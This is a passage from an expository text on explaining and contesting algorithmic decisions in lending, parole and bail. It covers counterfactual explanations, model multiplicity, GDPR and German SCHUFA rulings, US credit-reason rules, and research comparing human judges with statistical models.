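Suppose the toy bank treats its score as a percentage chance of repayment and lends when the score is above 50. If 60 per cent of people with a steady job and a missed payment would repay, approving our applicant is epistemically correct. The bank refuses because its model estimates only 40 per cent. If this applicant would have defaulted, the refusal is normatively correct by luck. "Correct" here means only that a decision fits the bank's own aims, so a decision can be correct in both senses and still be unfair.

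An explanation that clashes with common sense may not help an applicant overturn a decision. The clash might be a counterfactual showing that someone almost identical would have got the loan, LIME showing that asking for more money improves an applicant's chances, or an anchor showing that the model refuses everyone who meets some condition, even when other facts about them ought to be enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if common sense is right, such clashes show only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant, and that error may not affect the applicant at all.

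In one of their counterexamples, people are placed on a line from 0 to 1 according to their chance of repaying a loan, so someone at 0.2 has a 20 per cent chance. A bank that lends to people with more than a 50 per cent chance should approve everyone above 0.5, but its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 can truthfully complain that a very similar person, just above 0.25, would have got a loan. But the bank was right to refuse the first person, and its mistake was approving the other.

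The same thing can happen with real data. The researchers took 1,000 German credit records and trained a decision tree on 800 of them. The tree rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. A model that refuses a loan but would grant a slightly larger one is hard to defend, though the bank could reply that approving 1,382 would have been the mistake. The applicant might do better to challenge the model as a whole, because it was right in 68 per cent of the test cases, whereas approving everybody would have been right in 70 per cent. The researchers had deliberately let the tree grow too complicated.

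How discouraging this is depends on the standard of evidence. A nearby error doesn't justify overturning a refusal, but Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. An oddity like this seems worth a few minutes of an employee's time. But Freiesleben and colleagues note that most models make errors somewhere. If every nearby error triggered a review, almost everyone could demand one.

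### Better grounds for reversing a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence. The most straightforward is evidence that the bank's records are wrong. If our applicant can prove that the payment arrived on time, the score rises to 70 and the bank has no reason for the refusal. This argument assumes that the model is correct, but the bank can hardly deny that while it continues to use the model.

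An applicant has to show both that the record is wrong and that correcting it would change the outcome. If somebody without a steady job proved that their missed payment was a mistake, their score would rise only from 30 to 40, and the bank would still refuse them.

Sometimes the records are accurate but leave out something important. Suppose our applicant did miss the payment, but only because they were in hospital, and they had plenty of money in their account. The model has no feature for this. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and compare them to the drafts and version history that a student might produce when a teacher accuses them of cheating. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also prove that extra evidence does not increase the expected number of mistakes if the probabilities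 are exactly right and both kinds of mistake count equally.

In practice, the bank doesn't know how often people repay after missing a payment in hospital, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the hospital stay matters. A counterfactual can help by showing which assumption to challenge. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would have predicted a low risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain too little iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He has good reason to think the model is wrong about him, but he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to see that.

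The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Suppose another team had used the same records to produce the formula

score = 40 + 30J − 10M − 5JM

Only people with both a steady job and a missed payment would get a different score, 55 instead of 40. If exactly half of the past borrowers in that group repaid their loans, the two formulas are equally accurate, and our applicant's refusal depended on which one the bank happened to choose. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that others have called this problem a "crisis of justifiability".

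Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to sample many equally good models and tell applicants how much the models disagree. If 70 out of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever decision is correct. The chance that a randomly chosen model gets this applicant wrong is therefore at least 30 per cent. But that figure describes a random choice of model and does not show that this refusal was wrong, since the 70 models may be right. The disagreement shows that the bank had weak grounds for its decision, which is a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it automatically.

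In one real system, most people could not have challenged a prediction by arguing that a similarly accurate model would have made a different one. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Nearly 70 per cent got the same prediction from every model. On average, two models agreed on 91 per cent of people, and most of the disagreement concerned people near the cut-off. Earlier studies often found more disagreement, perhaps because their models only had to be accurate.

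Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this "a built-in appeal", because prisoners would automatically get the result of a successful objection. Among people who did not reoffend, the policy wrongly predicted that 27.8 per cent would, compared with an average of 43.0 per cent for single models trained without a search for smaller gaps between groups. But the share of actual reoffenders it missed rose from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. Among the 1,881 people, that is about 200 fewer false alarms and between 75 and 80 more missed reoffenders.

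Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off with the legal principle that doubts should benefit the defendant. The principle is harder to apply to loans, because the bank loses money when borrowers default. Approving everyone with a steady job and a missed payment would double the number of loans, and half of the new borrowers would probably default. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that groups of models that abstain from some predictions are more accurate and give fewer arbitrary answers. A bank could similarly send an application to a loan officer whenever its models disagree.

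An arbitrary score doesn't always lead to an arbitrary decision when a person decides. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, along with the rest of the application. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

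The officers had essays and recommendation letters to consider, and the university did not use the scores as cut-offs. The experiment also cannot rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be substantial when only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in. Still, a rejected applicant who showed that the other model had given them a 9 would not have shown that this was why they were rejected. They would also need to know how the officer used the score. Huang and Grote avoid this complication by assuming that the computer decides alone.

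### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could have asked whether a higher test score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have. He knew things about himself that no company could have used to choose the right counterfactual for him. Choosing the questions himself would also have made explanation hacking harder.

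The reason to limit the number of questions is that every answer reveals something about the model. The toy bank has only four kinds of applicant, so anyone who knew their own score and asked three more questions would know everyone's score. Each answer reveals less about a larger model, but with enough answers people could still reconstruct it or infer private information. A strict limit prevents this but leaves many possibilities unchecked. For example, someone with 20 questions could check only 20 of the 1,023 combinations of ten forbidden features. Huang and Grote suggest either starting with the most plausible suspicions or spreading the questions over different kinds of feature.

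People also need to know what to ask. A patient with unexplained headaches knows more about their own life than anyone else, but may need a doctor's questions to work out what is relevant. Huang and Grote would therefore like case workers with legal and statistical knowledge to help people choose their questions and understand the answers.

All this would be expensive. Banks would have to train and check several models instead of one, and pay people to consider new evidence. Companies would object to revealing their secrets, and people who understood a model could manipulate it. Huang and Grote expect such manipulation to benefit those who are already privileged. They don't settle how much cost is acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision-maker can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. This is persuasive for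 parole, but less so for very small loans, where an hour of a case worker's time could cost more than the lender would earn from the loan.

### Finding the record worth checking

Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals are much use even for finding errors in records. They imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that she would have got the mortgage with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain level, she would notice that her actual ratio was already below it. But the bank might instead tell her, for example, that she would have got the mortgage with a larger deposit, and she would never discover the error. It would be simpler to show her the records and ask whether they are correct.

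A person who finds a mistake still has to show that it mattered. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017) reports that a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, because of a high score from a program called COMPAS, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the inputs, but the company that made COMPAS kept secret how the program weighted its inputs, so he could not explain what difference the error made or persuade anyone to correct it.

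The Society Pages quotes an account in which Rodríguez got further by comparing his COMPAS results with other men's. He had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who would show him theirs. One had given the same answers except to question 19, and Rodríguez concluded that "this one answer is changing everything for me". He had worked out a counterfactual by hand and now knew which answer to dispute.

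This suggests that pessimism about counterfactuals goes too far. Freiesleben and colleagues' own argument about wrong records requires a counterfactual, because the applicant must show that correct data would have led to a different decision. Our loan applicant can use the bank's receipt to prove that the payment arrived on time, and the counterfactual to show that correcting the record would add 30 points and secure the loan. When the complaint is about race, a counterfactual alone may be enough for a review.

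Rodríguez still needed someone with the power to correct the score. He went back to the parole board in 2017 with the same faulty score and had to argue for parole despite it. The board released him that May.

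## What explanation does the law require?

To contest a refusal, an applicant usually needs information from the bank, so what the law makes the bank disclose matters a lot. The European Union's main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. The United States has no general law of this kind, but since the 1970s it has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

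### A right to an explanation, or only to information?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone and that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the company to give a person who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

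Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no duties. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) describes a dispute among scholars over whether the GDPR contains a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued for the limited reading. They said a company had to describe in general how its system worked but did not have to explain any particular decision, because legislators had kept that duty out of the binding text. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

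The answer affects what the loan applicant learns about the decision. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weight each factor had across all its decisions, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the toy bank's model, a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points for people without a job and by 30 for people with one, and the two groups are equally large. The average reduction is 20 points, which is wrong for every applicant in both groups.

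### When is a score already a decision?

The company that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, sells scores to banks, phone companies and shops. It says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), banks used to refer rejected customers to SCHUFA, which would reply that it had only supplied a probability and that the decision was the bank's.

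The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scoring in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had turned somebody down after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the person the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the data secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the calculation, even though it could, and the lender could not have explained it because it had not made it.

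So having a human at the end of the process does not necessarily exempt a decision from Article 22. Suppose the toy bank bought its scores from another company, and its loan officers refused almost everyone below 50. The other company would then have made the decision by calculating the score. But the Court did not settle how a rejected customer could prove that a bank had relied heavily on a score.

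### Why handing over the algorithm is not enough

The Court explained what "meaningful information" means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found them not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the check, and a court later agreed that it had not explained enough. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had already complied. The customer challenged that decision in a Viennese court, which referred the question to the Court in Luxembourg.

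The Court held that a company must explain, in a concise, easily understood form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do if they don't understand the information they receive.

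The Court added that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The toy bank could therefore probably comply by telling the applicant that, without the missed payment, the score would have been 70 and the bank would have approved the loan.

The reference to principles "actually applied" suggests that a post-hoc explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. A bank that gave a customer a plausible account of a model it did not use would then break the law, even if the customer understood the account perfectly. The Court did not prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other method, or say how to measure faithfulness.

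Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in knowing. A country may not automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. The Court's approach is close to de Laat's proposal for oversight bodies, except that the authority or court examines one dispute at a time.

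### Lightning and thunder in Karlsruhe

In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA did not have to reveal its formula. The court's new ruling, on 21 October 2026, contained something favourable to each side. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed on to other companies in the past year. Scores sent to the same bank put the probability that he would meet his obligations at between 2.13 and 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why they varied. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the most influential criteria. The Federal Court set that order aside and sent the case back, along with three similar ones.

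The Federal Court ruled for SCHUFA because the Dresden court had wrongly thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the man. It held that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA's calculation is automated, but that the right to an explanation also requires a significant effect on the person. A score has such an effect only if a third party relied heavily on it in deciding about a contract. The right may therefore not cover the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and sends to nobody else.

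The court then made the significant effect much easier to prove. Several appeal courts had put the whole burden of proof on the consumer. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025*, the appeal court in Nuremberg reasoned that SCHUFA could not be expected to help, because it had no more insight into a bank's decision than the customer did. Under the Federal Court's new rule, which Hubrig calls the lightning-and-thunder rule, the customer has to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

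A customer who gets this far is entitled to a fairly detailed explanation. SCHUFA's letter had rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". According to Pfitzer, the court found this insufficient because SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at the ratings and how it weighs them against one another. It must also address obvious inconsistencies, such as very different scores for the same person. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA cannot refuse to explain its method simply by calling it a business secret.

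Hubrig objects that people can now see how the system works only after it has hurt them, when they have already lost the loan or the flat. The ruling fits the GDPR's structure, which ties these rights to decisions with significant effects, but the drawback is real. Vredenburgh wanted explanations to help people plan as well as object. Somebody who intends to apply for a mortgage next year would like to know now what to change, but the ruling gives them no right to a detailed answer until a company has turned them down.

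### Two newer European rights

The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through the national laws of the member states since 20 November 2026, avoids some of these difficulties. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

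As Górski points out, this right has a much lower threshold than Article 22, because automated processing only has to be "involved". It would apply to the toy bank even if a loan officer studied every application carefully and sometimes overruled the score. The applicant would not have to show that the score was decisive, or rely on a presumption that it was. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information on the consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. A bank that subtracted points for living on a certain street would have to explain how a street counts as an economic circumstance.

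Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends a similar right beyond credit. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many that select job applicants. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives this right, so Górski concludes that borrowers will have to use the Consumer Credit Directive. Kyle Behm would have been a more typical user of Article 86 if he had applied for his supermarket job in Europe, because he needed to know what part the personality test had played.

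Under the AI Act, Article 86 was set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covered the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The right to an explanation would therefore formally be in force before the definition it depends on.

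### Reasons for refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses credit to give its specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score. This duty applies whether a computer or a person made the decision, so nobody has to prove that a score was decisive. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised lenders that using a complicated model does not excuse them from giving reasons. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which implements it, so it would remain if the regulator changed its advice.

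The reasons can be very short. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the toy bank could write only "recent missed payment". The applicant would learn which record to check, but not that they would have got the loan without the missed payment, or that a missed payment counts three times as much against people with jobs.

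The commentary also suggests two ways to find the principal reasons in a points system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just qualified. Much the same two comparisons produced different SHAP values for our applicant, and they can produce different reasons too. A lender may use either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results. The two suggested methods assume that each factor earns its own points, which is not true of the bank's formula.

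Outside credit, American law has required less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the six-year prison sentence that a judge had given Eric Loomis after seeing a report that included his high risk scores from COMPAS. Loomis had argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The court noted that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the scores, and that the judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

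The court did rule that a score may not determine the sentence and that reports containing one must warn judges about its weaknesses, including its secrecy. But Glenn Rodríguez's experience with the New York parole board casts doubt on whether checking the answers is enough. The Wisconsin court also accepted the judge's assurance that the score had not mattered, whereas the German court presumes that a score was decisive when a refusal follows it.

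Several states have tried to go further. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to give the principal reasons for unfavourable AI-assisted decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters, but postponed it the following year. California finalised rules in September 2025 that let people ask how automated technology reached an important decision about them, and gave companies until January 2027 to comply. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order cannot repeal state laws, but it makes lawsuits over them more likely.

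### Should the law demand a justification instead?

Górski argues that European law will achieve little if companies comply by using explanation software. Developers created tools like LIME and SHAP to find faults in their models, and the results mean little to most other people. In experiments that Górski cites, lawyers who saw passages of text with the most influential words marked did not know how to interpret them, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. A borrower who receives a list of weights is even worse off. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful.

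The proposed alternative, "justifiable AI", is based on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Like Babic and colleagues, Górski makes a comparison with judges, who must state the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. A judge who consults an expert witness cannot just write that the expert decided the matter, even if judges nearly always follow experts. Górski thinks a bank that buys a score should have to meet the same standard.

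A letter to the loan applicant might therefore describe the effect of the missed payment and give the bank's reason for the rule. Among past borrowers with steady jobs, 40% of those who had missed a payment later defaulted, compared with 5% of the others. The applicant could then question those figures.

Courts already require part of this. The European Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot comply by sending a formula, and the German court found a table of ratings inadequate. Neither court required a particular method. Both asked whether the person could understand how the company had used their data, and a page of raw SHAP values would probably fail that test. Górski also cites guidelines under which companies should explain why they consider certain kinds of data relevant. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, has endorsed these guidelines.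 Much of the criticism therefore applies to how companies comply rather than to what the law requires.

But this reply works only up to a point, as the German ruling shows. The claimant had also asked SCHUFA to explain the *Aussagekraft* of his score, meaning how informative it is. Pfitzer reports that the court found the word too vague and held that the GDPR gives people no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. A borrower can therefore learn how SCHUFA weighs a missed payment without learning whether good evidence supports that weight. Górski is right that this leaves out something people need, though a new German provision on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026, may fill some of the gap.

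Justifying a decision separately from explaining how it was made also carries a risk. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the borrower's file and the output of explanation software, with logical rules to keep them accurate. A fluent letter could persuade people to accept a wrong refusal, just as competent arguments persuaded people to accept wrong answers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. So the law should require companies to justify their decisions, while still requiring them to explain what they actually did.

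### What have regulators and courts enforced?

The largest penalty so far did not depend on the quality of an explanation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber almost 825 million euros. This was the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Software had suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated them too low, and had closed accounts permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were suspended. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

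The case concerned Article 22 and Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. An authority does not have to decide what a good explanation would look like to establish that no human reviewed a decision and that drivers received too little information. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations. But the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, so the fine came at least four years after them, and Uber has appealed. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved.

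Individuals have won less. In its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*, a regional court in Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay one claimant 3,000 euros for non-financial harm, but also made her pay three quarters of the costs of the case. The four people whose cases reached the Federal Court of Justice had asked about letters they received in 2023. After three years and three courts, they must return to court in Dresden, reword parts of their claims and show which scores affected a contract. If they win, SCHUFA will have to explain those scores, but it is already replacing the model that produced them.

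Hubrig reports that SCHUFA's new score, which the company began introducing in spring 2026, uses twelve criteria. Blasek (2025) counted more than 250 behind the older scores, over 100 of them partly hard to explain. Rudin recommends this kind of change, and it could help millions of people who will never go to court. The law may have encouraged it, but Blasek notes that SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before the first European ruling. The simpler score has not ended the complaints. In June 2026, vzbv published a report on customers who still found their scores hard to understand.

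## Do statistical models avoid the errors of human judgement?

European privacy law treats human review as a protection against decisions made by computers, as the fine against Uber showed. This protection works only if people notice a formula's mistakes without adding too many of their own. Decades before machine learning became common, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people do this.

### Experts against formulas

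In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them in the same way for everybody. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether students would succeed, prisoners would break parole or psychiatric patients would recover. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

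In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

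So a formula usually wins by a modest margin or draws. A draw still favours the formula when an expert's time is expensive.

Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took clinicians' diagnoses of psychiatric patients and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. The formula captured only how that clinician tended to weigh the test results, and used no information about the patients' true conditions. Yet it was usually more accurate than the clinician it copied, because it weighed the results the same way every time.

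*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about this kind of inconsistency. In one of the book's examples, an insurance company asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

### Why a more accurate model can be more biased

*Noise* relates the two kinds of error with a standard formula from statistics:

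mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error is the gap between a judgement and the true value. Squaring the errors stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates and makes large errors count for more. Bias is the average error. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how widely they scatter around their average.

Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing a court date is 30 per cent, and three judges estimate it at 20, 50 and 35. Their average is 35, so their bias is 5. The estimates differ from that average by 15, 15 and 0, so noise² is (225 + 225 + 0) / 3 = 150. The mean squared error is bias² + noise², or 25 + 150 = 175. Averaging the three squared errors directly gives the same answer, since (100 + 400 + 25) / 3 = 175.

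Suppose a model gives every defendant like this one a risk of 40 per cent. Its bias is 10 and its noise is 0, so its mean squared error is 100. The model is twice as biased as the judges but considerably more accurate.

Greater accuracy therefore doesn't prove impartiality. The model is perfectly consistent, but the formula measures only the size of its errors, not their cause. The extra 10 points might come from something harmless, or from the street where the defendant lives. Even a model with a bias of zero could be partial. If it rated every man 10 points too high and every woman 10 points too low, and there were equal numbers of each, its average error would be zero and its mean squared error would be 100, again better than the judges' 175.

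Averaging several people's judgements can also reduce noise, without a model. The average of the three judges' estimates is 35, which has a squared error of only 25. *Noise* recommends averaging independent judgements for this reason, although few courts could afford three judges for every bail hearing.

### Dice and lunch breaks

Some of the best-known evidence of irrelevant influences on judges comes from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. In one of their experiments, German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand, in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave an average of 7.81 months.

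This is an example of anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier study of trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average. A computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who heard a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who heard a demand for 12 months. In both studies, each additional month in the demand added about twelve days to the sentence.

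The participants judged written cases with no defendant present, so the effect could be smaller in a real courtroom. But they knew the dice had nothing to do with the crime, which makes it hard to argue that they were responding to useful information.

Anchoring is a cognitive bias, but when judges anchor on the sentences prosecutors demand, the result can be either statistical bias or noise. If prosecutors always demand too much, sentences will be too long on average, which is bias. If their demands vary at random from case to case, some sentences will be too long and others too short, which is noise. A formula that does not use the prosecutor's demand avoids both problems, though a language model that reads the whole case file might not.

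A more famous study is much less convincing. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 hearings before Israeli parole boards, as Corbyn reported in *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65 per cent after the judges took a meal break. The researchers suggested that the judges may have been mentally tired and defaulted to refusing, the easier option. People who favour algorithms often cite this result because computers don't need breaks.

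Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases were not heard in random order. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before each break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took account of legal representation.

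*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) offers another explanation, which this reply does not address. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, and unfavourable ones about five. If a judge puts off cases that look long shortly before a break, the cases heard then will mostly be short ones, which tend to end in refusal. The approval rate would then fall during each session even if the judge would have decided every case the same way at any other time. In Glöckner's simulation, this produced a drop similar in size to the one in the study.

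Tired judges may still be harsher, but hunger alone is unlikely to cut the approval rate from 65 per cent to almost zero. The dice experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled who saw which number.

### The New York bail study

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, recommend separating three questions when comparing judges with a model in real cases: how well the model predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with its help. A model could predict fairly well and still do worse than judges. It could also outperform judges without helping them, for instance because they ignore it.

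Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained the algorithm on part of the data to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. The algorithm built a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The researchers then tested it on defendants who were not in the training data.

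Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come to court, just as nobody knows whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid the loan. If the algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge kept in jail, the records can't show who was right.

The researchers got round this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on the schedule, so judges who work in the same place at similar times see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 out of 100, and 14 miss court. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released. If 7 of those 10 missed court, detaining them would have left 80 people released and 11 missed appearances, compared with the strict judge's 14. This comparison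 uses only observed outcomes, because the lenient judge had released everyone the algorithm chose to detain.

Writing on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein reports that the strictest judges could have achieved a 75.8 per cent larger reduction in crime while detaining the same number of people, or the same reduction while detaining only 48.2 per cent as many. The study uses "crime" here as shorthand for missing court, although people who miss court are also more likely to be arrested again.

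The study estimates that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained, and the researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. If judges had detained them for good reasons missing from the records, such as threats made in court, the estimates are too high. The researchers tested this assumption and found that the algorithm still did better than the judges unless the detained defendants were far riskier than released defendants with similar records.

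The most damaging result for the judges, which does not depend on this assumption, is that they released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear in court and 62.7 per cent were arrested again. Still, more than four in ten did come to court. Sunstein acknowledges that algorithms are rarely "spectacularly superior" and cannot predict individual cases with certainty.

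Courthouse News reports a more cautious estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who found that at least 20 per cent of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct. Rambachan's method allows for the fact that judges may care more about some errors than others or know things that the records omit. Because the estimate is a minimum, the remaining judges may also make systematic mistakes.

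Experiments can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking people about defendants whose later behaviour is already known. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reported nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was wider when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such quick feedback, so the condition without it is closer to their work. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant.

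### Sunstein's "current offense bias"

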